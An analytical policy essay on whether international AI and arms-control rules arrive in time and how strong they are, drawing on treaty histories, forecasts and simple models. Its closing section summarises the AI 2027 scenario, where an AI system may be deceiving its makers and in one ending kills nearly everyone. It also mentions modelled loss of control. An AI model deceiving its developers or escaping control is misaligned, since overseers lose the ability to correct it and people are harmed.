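- The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year.
- The United States proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, as KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.
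- António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

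In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, blamed slow diplomats for the result. The record suggests diplomats were ready some time ago. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the expert group's final report already set out "elements for an instrument". A month before the conference, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by A News. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban took 15 months to write a treaty after leaving the CCW. The refusal of a few military powers held up the talks on autonomous weapons, and better drafting would not have changed their minds.

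Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states use the Oslo method for autonomous weapons too. It would almost certainly be faster, but it would probably leave out the countries developing the most advanced of these weapons. Campaigners who want those countries in the treaty have had a reason to stay in a forum those countries can block.

If the experts recommend a binding protocol in late 2028, CCW members would still have to adopt it, and it would take effect six months after 20 states accepted it. The CCW's newest protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, took three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would take effect in late 2031, 18 years after governments agreed to start talking. In 2021 The Japan Times described these weapons as still in development, with one alleged use, a drone attack in Libya. By November 2026,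 activists were saying that drones that can strike targets on their own were already in some conflict zones, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

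*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces the history of the Council of Europe's AI convention through documents and interviews. The Council's governments made AI a priority in July 2019 and set up a committee that September to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. The committee published a feasibility study in December 2020, consulted more than 200 participants in 2021 and listed possible elements of a treaty that December. A new committee received a mandate to negotiate the treaty from 2022.

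Serious negotiation started only in spring 2023 because European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks. The EU was still writing its own AI Act, and the Commission wanted a formal mandate from EU governments first, which it got in November 2022. American officials had no federal AI law to guide them either, and they pressed for general principles and a focus on AI used by governments. Unfinished domestic law can therefore delay a treaty, even though treaties are partly meant to advance domestic law.

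Talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention took little more than a year once they were under way. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024), and signing began that September. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), 20 months after signing.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* had 21 signatures and one ratification by October 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. It enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. It therefore cannot enter into force before February 2027, and will probably take much longer.

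The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from members. No EU country has signed separately, although 27 of the Council's 46 members belong to the EU. Unless more countries sign, the three ratifications can only come from 15 states, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and San Marino.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the legal scholar Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons for the delay between signing and ratification. Ratification is much more work than signing because it may require a parliamentary vote, talks between ministries and changes to national law. Entry into force would also start regular meetings of the parties, which could build shared expectations about what the treaty's broad wording requires. A government gets good publicity from signing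 and may be in no hurry to face those expectations.

Hoxtell reports that the negotiators chose a flexible text partly to attract many countries, and exempted most private companies and the use of AI for national security. Countries have signed the resulting convention, but so far hardly any have ratified it. Its entry into force may not change much in the EU, because the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. When the rules take effect for those companies depends on the dates in the Act, some of which the EU has postponed.

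The table compares the four treaty processes. The Council of Europe's negotiating period includes the months in which the Commission held up the talks.

| Stage | Chemical weapons | Cluster munitions | Council of Europe AI convention | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 12 years | 3 months after leaving the CCW | 27 months | 13 years |
| Negotiation | 12 years | 15 months | 28 months | 24 months planned |
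| Finished text to first signatures | 4 months | 6 months | 4 months | – |
| First signatures to entry into force | 51 months | 20 months | 27 months in December 2026, still running | – |
| Independent inspection | Within two months of entry into force | None | None | Undecided |

### What 128 arms-control agreements can show

Four cases are too few to show what makes treaties slow. In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University invited about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students to spend two days working on its database of 128 agreements. Two of the resulting studies are relevant to timing.

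*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined the ratification gap, the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. The gap did not depend to a statistically significant degree on how many verification mechanisms a treaty had, whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether it had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers suspect that domestic politics matters more, and point to the United States, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

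The result is only weak evidence against the view that strict inspection always deters governments from joining. The ratification gap is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how long ratification took. A treaty that every signatory ratified within two years has the same gap today as one that took twenty. The large gaps are concentrated in a handful of agreements, which leaves little variation for a statistical test to explain, and the number of verification mechanisms is a crude measure of how intrusive they are. The explanation from domestic politics comes from the literature and from individual cases, not from the data.

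Updating the data could also matter. The database puts the gap for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, at 25%. The researchers note that, according to UN records, 25 of the 143 signatories, or about 17%, have now yet to ratify it.

A more basic problem is that the database contains only agreements that governments concluded, so it omits negotiations that failed over demands for inspections. For example, major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, as Wan and colleagues mention. Strict verification may therefore prolong negotiations by years, or prevent an agreement, without widening the ratification gap.

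A treaty's condition for entry into force has an obvious effect on timing, but the study did not test it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Several have not, so it is still not in force after 30 years, despite having far more ratifications than the cluster munitions treaty needed.

Wan and colleagues used the same database to classify agreements by how they check compliance. Nearly 40% have no oversight. The number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s, then rose to two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

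A simple count like this is easier to trust than a null result, and a few classification errors would not erase a fall from 17 to two in two decades. The zero is less certain, because the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone obliges its members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Whether it counts as new verification depends on how one treats an agreement that relies on an existing inspectorate. The count also doesn't show why the number fell. Governments may have lost interest in inspections, or they may already have had treaties for the weapons that were easiest to inspect. For AI, the safest inference is that few diplomats now working have negotiated an inspection system from scratch.

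### Guest's forecast for a US-China agreement

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made one of the few numerical forecasts of how long an AI safety treaty would take. He imagined the United States and China agreeing to ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with dangerous goals. Monitoring devices on chips, inspections and dedicated institutions would check compliance, and members would restrict AI chip exports to nonmembers.

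Guest thought such an agreement was not feasible until a risk awareness moment had occurred, his term for the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible, though not certain. It may follow an accident, a speech or a gradual change of opinion. He gave a 90% probability that the agreement would need such a moment among policymakers in at least one of the two countries, and about 60% that it would also need one among the general public. One worried government might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

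The rest of the forecast assumes that these moments have happened among policymakers and the public in both countries, and that at least ten experienced people in AI governance are working mainly on getting the agreement. Under those conditions, Guest estimated a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree informally on what they wanted and, if they did, a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. The chance of both is about 40%. He found no data on how often proposed agreements get made, so both estimates rest on his own judgement.

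If serious negotiations began, he expected a signature about four years after the risk awareness moments, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He reached this estimate by reference-class forecasting, which starts from how long similar things have taken and then adjusts for what is special about the case. At the four-month doubling time reported for AI models this year, four years would contain twelve doublings.

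| Reference class | Weight | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| IAEA safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

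The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest then shortened it by about half a year overall, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to move quickly. He also thought that AI could help negotiators find compromises and that preparatory work could save time. Other factors partly offset these reductions. AI is harder to verify than most nuclear weapons, international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War, and frightened leaders might delay deliberately while they learned which safety measures worked.

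The average depends heavily on the safeguards agreements, under which countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The other four classes average 3.3 years. The safeguards figure also covers a longer stretch, from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the safeguards taking effect, while the others run from the start of talks or the first written proposal to signature. Guest acknowledges that the classes overlap and that they omit progress made before formal negotiations. On the strictest reading, the 13 years of talks about autonomous weapons would not count as negotiating time.

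Guest gave a 70% chance that the agreement would be completely in force, or at least mostly followed informally, within six months of signature. This is the most optimistic and least supported part of the forecast. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 51 months to go from signature to entry into force, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions took 20. Guest's agreement could move faster because it would need far fewer ratifications, and he thought it at least 40% likely to be less formal than a treaty. But he did not examine how long verification systems take to build, and he said that more thought could move the 70% to anywhere between 40% and 80%. He also did not estimate how long the world would have between a risk awareness moment and a point of no return, so it is unclear whether four years would be soon enough.

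### Can fear make talks faster?

Fear may speed up an agreement by more than half a year. Bennett finds that arms-control treaties need a sense of urgency to get started, either because someone has used a weapon to horrific effect or because disaster seems close. If that is right, an average over ordinary treaties is a poor guide to how governments behave after a near-catastrophe.

The best example is the Partial Test Ban Treaty. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a nuclear test ban in Geneva since October 1958 without success. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following July, negotiators from the three countries met in Moscow and agreed on a text in less than two weeks. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August 1963, nine months after the crisis, and it entered into force on 10 October.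 If the crisis was equivalent to a risk awareness moment, the treaty was signed in less than half the shortest time in Guest's interval.

The negotiators could move that fast because much of the work was already done. The United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Fear then led the Soviets to accept it, which fits Bennett's account of treaties being delayed until an opportunity arises.

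The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out the hardest issue, underground testing. A country could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from outside its rival's territory, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil. The two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, so the treaty permitted underground tests, and both countries carried out hundreds more. Fear had led them to agree quickly on banning the tests each could detect for itself, but more than sixty years later, the 1996 treaty that bans underground tests has still not entered into force.

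Wan and colleagues believe that independent verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Bennett thinks trust helps but is not essential, because states join these treaties out of self-interest. The test ban gives Bennett's view some support, since Washington and Moscow had little trust in each other in 1963. But it did not involve inspections, so it doesn't show whether rivals who distrust each other would accept them.

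An agreement on AI training looks more like the ban on underground nuclear tests. Satellites can show a rival building a large data centre, but not what model it is training there. After a severe scare, the United States and China might agree within months on a hotline or on warning each other about accidents. Limits on training runs would depend on monitoring technology that both governments trusted, which cannot be developed in a fortnight, even by a frightened government. Guest ranked developing such monitoring as the most promising preparation to make before a risk awareness moment.

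## Why timing and strength are separate variables

A quick US–China agreement without limits on training runs would be too weak to stop a dangerous run, while a strict agreement with inspectors might come after the dangerous run had happened. The two failures call for different preparation, but readers can't tell them apart in a scenario that records only "governance failed".

Rating governance only from weak to strong shows whether a rule could prevent the harm, but not whether the rule would take effect before the intervention window closes.

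### The four combinations

| | In time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Israel's first COVID-19 lockdown, March 2020 | Canada's ban on cod fishing, 1992 |
| **Weak** | Britain's asbestos dust rules, 1931 | Britain's revised asbestos rules, 1969 |

Israel entered a strict lockdown on 19 March 2020, when it had 648 confirmed cases and no deaths. Loewenthal, Abadi and colleagues (2020), in *COVID‐19 pandemic‐related lockdown*, used data from Apple's maps to find when people in each of 37 mostly rich countries began to stay at home. Italians began on 25 February, earlier than Israelis, but Italy had already recorded ten deaths by then, while Israel was still almost three weeks away from that number. Whether a measure is in time therefore depends on how far the danger has progressed, not on the date. It also depends on which harm the measure is meant to prevent, since Israel's lockdown came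 in time for the first wave but the country had to lock down again that September.

Canada's cod ban was strong but late. In 1989 an internal government review confirmed that officials had greatly overestimated how many northern cod were left, and scientists recommended halving the catch, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. The government ignored them. By 1992 the breeding stock had fallen to about 1% of its earlier level, and Canada closed the commercial fishery. It reopened the fishery 32 years later with a limit of 18,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, 2024), compared with roughly 250,000 tonnes caught each year in the late 1980s. The stock has reached only 38% of its 1960s peak, as TerraDaily reported, although changing water temperatures may be partly responsible. Halving the catch in 1989 would have been a weaker measure than the ban but might have done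 more good.

Britain's 1931 asbestos rules were the world's first, but Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes how little they constrained anyone. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the builders and insulation workers who used the material. The authorities brought two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. By the time the rules were revised in 1969, most experts had accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal within a year. But the new dust limit was set without regard to cancer, and the researcher Julian Peto later told a government inquiry that about one in ten workers exposed at that limit would develop asbestosis, a lung disease. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1998–99.

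The cod ban and the 1931 asbestos rules failed for different reasons. The cod ban had enough legal force, but there were too few fish left to protect, and a stricter law could not have brought them back. The asbestos rules came decades before asbestos use peaked, but they did not cover most of the people at risk, which Parliament could have fixed at any time. Lawmakers can strengthen a weak early rule while there is still time to prevent harm, but no change to a late rule can undo the harm that came before it.

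Governments may leave a weak rule alone for a long time. The 1931 asbestos rules stayed largely unchanged for 38 years, and they also led to false reassurance. In 1964 researchers presented a study of workers from the regulated part of a Rochdale factory as evidence that the danger might be over. Asbestos cancers take 20 years or more to appear, so the study could not yet have shown whether the cleaner conditions were safe.

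### Harm that accumulates

How much a late start matters depends on how the harm arises. Some harm accumulates, so each year without adequate rules adds to the total. A Dutch estimate quoted by Gee and Greenberg suggests that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims, an average of about 1,200 for each year of delay. The figure comes from a study for Greenpeace, which campaigned on the subject, but the basic pattern is not in dispute. A ban in 1980, though late, would still have saved many people.

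A year's delay does not always do the same amount of harm. In an epidemic the harm rises quickly, because each infected person infects others. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a modelling study of England, puts first-wave deaths at 48,600 and estimates that locking down a week earlier would have cut them to 25,600, while locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that some AI failures could spread in a similar way through connected systems. The harm from delay would then compound, while the burden of acting early, such as extra safeguards on a model, would accumulate without compounding.

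Loewenthal and colleagues tried to measure timing and strictness separately. For each country, they calculated the gap between the start of social distancing and the tenth death. This gap explained 38% of the variation in the logarithm of death rates, or 64% when they left out Japan, which had unusually few deaths. A delay of about seven and a half days was associated with a doubling of deaths. Neither the strictness nor the length of the lockdown correlated significantly with death rates.

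This is good evidence that timing mattered, but poor evidence that strictness didn't matter. Governments facing worse outbreaks tended to choose stricter measures, which can make those measures look useless even when they save lives. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* compared 130 countries and shows signs of this. Among countries that limited gatherings 8 to 14 days after their first death, 75% chose the strictest version, compared with 60% of those that acted before any deaths. The results also varied by measure. Closing schools early seemed to help, while for international travel, stricter controls were consistently associated with fewer deaths.

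### Kim's model of a late start

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, builds a small mathematical model of accumulating harm from AI. The model represents technology and institutions as logistic curves, the S-shaped curves that many innovations follow as they spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again. Both curves run from 0 to 1, and time t is in years from the release of ChatGPT.

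The technology curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − 1))), with k = ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.386.

Kim derives k from an estimate that the computing power used to train AI doubles every six months, and places the midpoint one year after ChatGPT's release. The institutional curve, I(t), is the share of the problem that rules cover:

I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n(t − L − D/2))), with n = 2 ln 9 / D.

L is the time until coverage reaches 10%, and D is how long it then takes to reach 90%, so the midpoint falls at L + D/2. For the EU AI Act, Kim sets L at 1.67 years, the time from ChatGPT's release to the Act's entry into force. Kim sets D at two years, the time the original text allowed before most duties applied.

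The burden on society is the area between the curves wherever technology is ahead:

H = ∫ max(S − I, 0) dt.

Two years after ChatGPT, S is 0.80 and I is 0.19, so the burden is growing at a rate of 0.61 a year. The baseline total burden is about 1.51, equivalent to a year and a half of fully spread technology with no rules. Starting a year earlier (L = 0.67) cuts the total burden by 64.2%, while halving the rollout to one year (D = 1) cuts it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that governments should put early action ahead of administrative efficiency.

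The comparison between "intervention timing" and "enforcement efficiency" is between two timing levers, not between timing and strength, because L covers the recognition and decision lags and D covers the implementation lag. The ratio of about two to one also follows largely from the midpoint formula, in which taking a year off L moves the midpoint by a year and taking a year off D moves it by six months. The formula does not measure which year is easier to save. The conclusion does have some independent support, since even an instant rollout at the original start date would cut the burden by only about half. But the rollout can also get longer. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 stretches D to about 3.3 years and raises the burden to 2.18.

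Coverage always reaches 100% in Kim's model, so every law eventually solves the whole problem. The technology curve also levels off after about five years, which rules out obsolescence. Kim fairly describes the percentages as illustrations of a structure rather than predictions, but that structure cannot represent a weak rule.

A ceiling on coverage is one way to add strength. With a ceiling of 0.9, the institutional curve becomes 0.9 × I(t), and a tenth of the problem is never covered. The rows with a ceiling in this table are new calculations using Kim's equations, not Kim's results.

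| Case | Burden over 5 years | Burden over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Start a year earlier | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Halve the rollout | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Baseline with a ceiling of 0.9 | 1.74 | 2.74 |
| Start a year earlier, with a ceiling of 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.85 |

The ceiling adds about 0.23 to the burden over five years and 1.23 over fifteen. Starting a year earlier lowers the burden by 0.97 over either period. Timing therefore matters about four times as much as this loss of strength over five years, but strength matters somewhat more over fifteen. The two effects are equal a little over twelve years after ChatGPT's release, in 2035. Strength matters more over longer periods because a gap in coverage adds to the burden every year until somebody closes it, while an early start lowers it once by a fixed amount.

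Kim advises setting up a preliminary regime quickly, perhaps through guidelines, instead of waiting for a flawless law. A rule that starts a year early but covers only 90% of the problem stays ahead of a complete rule on the original schedule for between eleven and twelve years. If the early rule covers only half the problem, which is a generous estimate for voluntary guidelines, it falls behind after about three and a half years. Quick guidelines are therefore worth having as a stopgap if a stronger law still arrives when it otherwise would have. But they can leave people worse off if they take the pressure off legislators, as Britain's 1931 rules may have done.

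### Harm with a point of no return

Some harms can be prevented only within a limited window, rather than building up year by year. Delay does no harm if the rule still arrives before the window closes, but after that even a perfect rule can't prevent the harm. Cutting a lag from six years to five makes no difference if the window lasts three years, because the rule is too late either way, or if it lasts eight, because the rule is in time either way. The cut matters only if the window closes between the fifth and sixth years.

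Many real cases combine the two patterns. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulative path, in which smaller harms from AI build up past a critical threshold. The cod followed a similar path, as each year of overfishing seemed tolerable until the stock collapsed.

Delay adds risk even before the window closes, because usually nobody knows when it will close. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models irreversible loss of control over AI with a hazard rate, the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already. At 1% a month, the probability is about 11% over a year and 38% over four years. In expectation, a point of no return at an unknown date therefore behaves much like harm that accumulates.

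The same arithmetic shows how strength depends on time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap for four years would create a 38% chance of catastrophe. A cap also cannot undo earlier risk, and Gan notes that a late pause "cannot repair a violation that occurs before it begins".

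Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of building a stronger one, which grows with each gain in capability. Each month without a rule adds to the first danger, but the second depends on how far development gets before the rule arrives, not on how long the rule takes. A government with a three-year lag faces little of the second danger if development stalls, and a great deal if it speeds up.

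Waiting might still be worthwhile if governments learn from it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, distinguishes learning by waiting, which delays a technology's benefits, from learning by doing, which risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous. A government that delays regulating AI while companies deploy it is mostly relying on learning by doing, so it may reach the point of no return while still learning where that point is.

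### How often would an agreement arrive in time?

Guest (*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, 2023) forecast that the US and China would sign an agreement about four years after the risk awareness moments, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. He gave no length for the window, so the calculation here compares this lag with several assumed window lengths.

A lognormal distribution suits durations because they cannot be negative and a few run very long. It also fits Guest's numbers of two, four and eight years, since each is double the one before. With a median of four years, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 2 / 1.645, or about 0.42. The chance that the lag is shorter than a window of W years is then Φ(ln(W/4) / 0.42), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column is this chance multiplied by Guest's 40% chance that the two countries would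 negotiate seriously.

| Window after the risk awareness moments | Chance that signature comes in time, given serious talks | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 2% |
| 3 years | 25% | 10% |
| 4 years | 50% | 20% |
| 5 years | 70% | 28% |
| 8 years | 95% | 38% |

Lengthening the window from three years to five nearly triples the overall chance. Beyond eight years, extra time adds almost nothing, because the chance of serious talks caps it at 40%.

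Which variable deserves more effort therefore depends on the length of the window. If it lasts three years, preparation that halved the typical lag to two years would raise the overall chance from 10% to about 33%, while raising the chance of serious talks from 40% to 60% would bring it only to 15%. With an eight-year window, raising the chance of talks would help more, bringing the overall chance to 57%, compared with 40% from halving the lag.

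These figures are probably too high because they measure time to signature, and rules take effect later. If rules took effect six months after signature, the overall chance would be about 5% for a three-year window and 24% for a five-year one. If they took 51 months, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, the chance would be close to zero for both windows. Multiplying by 40% also assumes that the odds of talks do not depend on the length of the window. A frightening incident might make governments more willing to negotiate because it shows that little time is left.

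### The Bristol estimate

A 2023 forecast produced under the Bristol AI Safety Centre addresses the question Guest had left open. It gives at least a 40% chance that there will be time to implement his agreement before it stops being useful. This estimate does not include the 40% chance that serious talks begin, so it should be compared with the middle column of the table rather than the last. In the middle column, 40% corresponds to a window of a little over three and a half years.

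The forecast's own inputs imply a much longer window:

- **Risk awareness.** The forecast gives a 44% chance that American policymakers were already having such a moment in 2023. For China it gives 54% in the summary and 57% in the body. It also gives a 60% chance of such a moment by 2026 if none had yet occurred.
- **Negotiation.** It adopts Guest's four years, although its author's own first guess was one or two.
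- **Implementation.** It allows 6 to 12 months for oversight to start working.
- **The window.** It lists three ways the agreement could become useless: AI that no longer needs much hardware, a political takeover by AI, and an economy too dependent on AI to regulate it. The last is the earliest likely one, with a 60–80% chance of occurring about two years before transformative AI, meaning AI that could push world economic growth above 20% a year.
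- **Transformative AI.** It takes a median date of 2045 from a review of published forecasts.

Together, these central estimates imply that a risk awareness moment in 2026 would lead to a working agreement in about 2031, twelve years before the window closes in about 2043. That makes 40% look far too low. But the review's 10th percentile for transformative AI was 2025, which would put the end of the window in 2023. Whether 40% is too low depends on how likely the early dates are, and the forecast contains no calculation that combines them with the other inputs. Its author explains the 40% mainly by scepticism about short timelines.

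If a working agreement arrives in 2031 and dependence on AI sets in two years before transformative AI, the agreement comes too late if transformative AI arrives before 2033. By the review's standards, 2033 was an early date in 2023. It is a much less extreme assumption in December 2026, now that METR has found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did until October 2025. The start of the lag has also slipped. If the risk awareness moments came only now, Guest's median would put signature in late 2030 and implementation in 2031, and any further wait would delay both.

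A risk awareness moment has no official date, so nobody can say whether the 60% forecast for 2026 came true. For the same reason, the start of the clock in the table above would be hard to identify even afterwards.

### Is timing just part of strength?

One of several objections to giving scenarios a separate timing axis is that a late rule is simply a weak rule, since a rule that does not yet constrain anyone has no strength. Climate policy best supports this objection. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) calculated the latest year in which the world could begin serious emission cuts and still have a 67% chance of staying below 2 °C of warming in 2100. That year was 2035 if the share of renewable energy rose by 2 percentage points a year, and 2045 if it rose by 5 points a year. Accepting only a 5% risk of missing the target brought the date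 forward to 2022.

The length of the window therefore depends on the strength of the policy, and a planner cannot state one without the other, but they are still separate variables. A stronger climate policy extends the window by ten years, but starting in 2050 would be too late under either policy. Gan's model has a similar trade-off for AI. In his main scenario, making the most capable model meet the risk ceiling takes at least 17.2 months of safety research, even with all computing power devoted to it. Each halving of the permitted risk would add about 2.9 months. A regulator can therefore trade strictness against speed within limits, but those limits depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

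Another objection is that timing and strength share causes. Both depend on political will and on state capacity, meaning a government's ability to write and enforce rules. Countries with expert regulators may act early and firmly, and countries without them may do neither. If so, most of the probability lies in the early-and-strong and late-and-weak combinations, and one axis is enough. The asbestos and cod cases count against this. Canada had the same fisheries department and the same scientists in 1989, when it ignored a recommendation to halve the catch, and in 1992, when it closed the fishery. Political will can change much faster than state capacity, and it often arrives with the disaster, which produces strong rules that come late.

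Fast rules may also be weaker because they are fast. Governments can agree quickly if they leave out whatever powerful people oppose, as the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. California's second attempt at a frontier AI law was milder than the first. The COVID-19 data on gatherings lean the same way, since the countries that moved last were the most likely to choose the strictest limits. This possible trade-off is a reason to keep timing and strength on separate axes, because a planner who merges them can no longer see it.

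The hardest objection is that governance often arrives because AI capability has produced an alarming event, so its date is not a free choice. The Option Space, a newsletter, argues that ChatGPT's release opened a "policy window" in this way. Amendments to the EU AI Act and new AI safety institutes followed, but no binding international agreement did. Guest adds that deliberate campaigning could bring a risk awareness moment forward.

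If incidents prompt governance, its calendar date depends partly on the speed of AI, which undermines any scenario set that varies the two independently. "Fast AI, rules in 2029" and "slow AI, rules in 2029" differ in more than speed, because in the slow scenario the rules may have arrived without any incident to prompt them. That could happen, but it needs its own explanation. Faster progress brings warnings sooner but leaves less time between the warning and the point of no return.

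### Building scenarios when the variables depend on each other

The simplest fix is to measure timing from a warning instead of from a calendar date. Each scenario then has two intervals, the time from a given type of incident until the rules begin to work and the time from the same incident until the window closes. The speed of AI progress remains a separate variable and mostly affects the second interval. Lags measured this way are also easier to compare with those of past treaties and laws, whose records consist of intervals.

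Dependence between timing and strength needs explicit numbers, even rough ones. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that rules arrive in time and a 40% chance that they are strong:

| How the two relate | Chance of strong rules if they arrive in time | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 20% |
| Fast rules tend to be weak | 20% | 10% |
| Capable governments are both fast and strict | 70% | 35% |

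The planner's two headline forecasts are the same in every row, but the chance of adequate governance in time varies by a factor of three and a half. Multiplying the two forecasts together in a scenario set implicitly assumes the first row.

Convergence Analysis describes two established ways to handle linked parameters in larger models. Kilian and colleagues used general morphological analysis, which drops combinations of values that look implausible. Their judgements of plausibility came from expert forecasts, so if experts assume that strong governance is also timely, the method will discard the strong-but-late combination before anyone has examined it. Clarke and colleagues instead mapped 26 parameters and the influences between them. A map for timing might run from capability to incidents, from incidents to political will, and from political will separately to arrival time and strength.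 Convergence Analysis warns that such maps take a lot of preparation and can break if one link is wrong.

A scenario should also record how long governance lasts after it arrives. As Kolt and colleagues note, President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI safety in January 2025, about 15 months after President Biden signed it. The order came early by most standards, but it was no longer in force for any harm whose window was still open after the revocation.

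A timing axis is worth including in a scenario set when changing the arrival time, with strength held constant, changes which policy is best. If all the policies being considered would take effect within the window, the date does not affect the choice and the axis can be left out. Timing does matter for a US–China agreement, because a three-year window favours spending on faster negotiation and inspection, while an eight-year window favours spending on the willingness to negotiate.

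## Scenarios in which adequate governance arrives too late

Writers of AI scenarios usually give precise dates for AI capabilities but time governance to suit the plot. Readers can still work out when governance arrives relative to capabilities by noting when a rule first constrains somebody and what AI can already do by then.

### Where the arrival date is hidden

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company month by month. By March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than its best engineers, and by September it has one, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. Officials learn of this progress early, when the company shows its strongest model to the National Security Council in February. By May the president's advisers think AGI is close but disagree about what to do. The public first hears of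 Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the system may be deceiving its makers. The government sets up a joint committee with the company to oversee Agent-4 only after the leak.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee lets Agent-4 keep working, the company has a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) by the end of 2027, and AI kills nearly everybody in 2030. In the other, the committee slows the work, replaces Agent-4 with systems that people can check, and reaches a controllable superintelligence a few months later, in 2028.

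Oversight begins in October 2027 in both endings, which differ in how the committee uses its powers. The comparison therefore varies the strength of governance but not its timing, so it cannot show whether a weaker committee in March would have done better than a strict one in October. Most of the delay was in deciding to act, since officials had seen Agent-4's predecessors eight months before they acted.

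*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary mainly in the speed and concentration of AI development, but they draw on a longer list of factors. According to the Centre's account of its method, its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine that they judged fairly independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations, then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

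One of the nine factors is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, that restricts AI development above some threshold. The factor has no date, so a treaty signed in 2028 and one signed in 2031 both count as a yes. The researchers also left out some likely influences on the date, such as a public backlash or a company crossing its own safety limits, because these come earlier in the chain of causes. They added dates only when they wrote out each scenario year by year and outside experts commented on the drafts.

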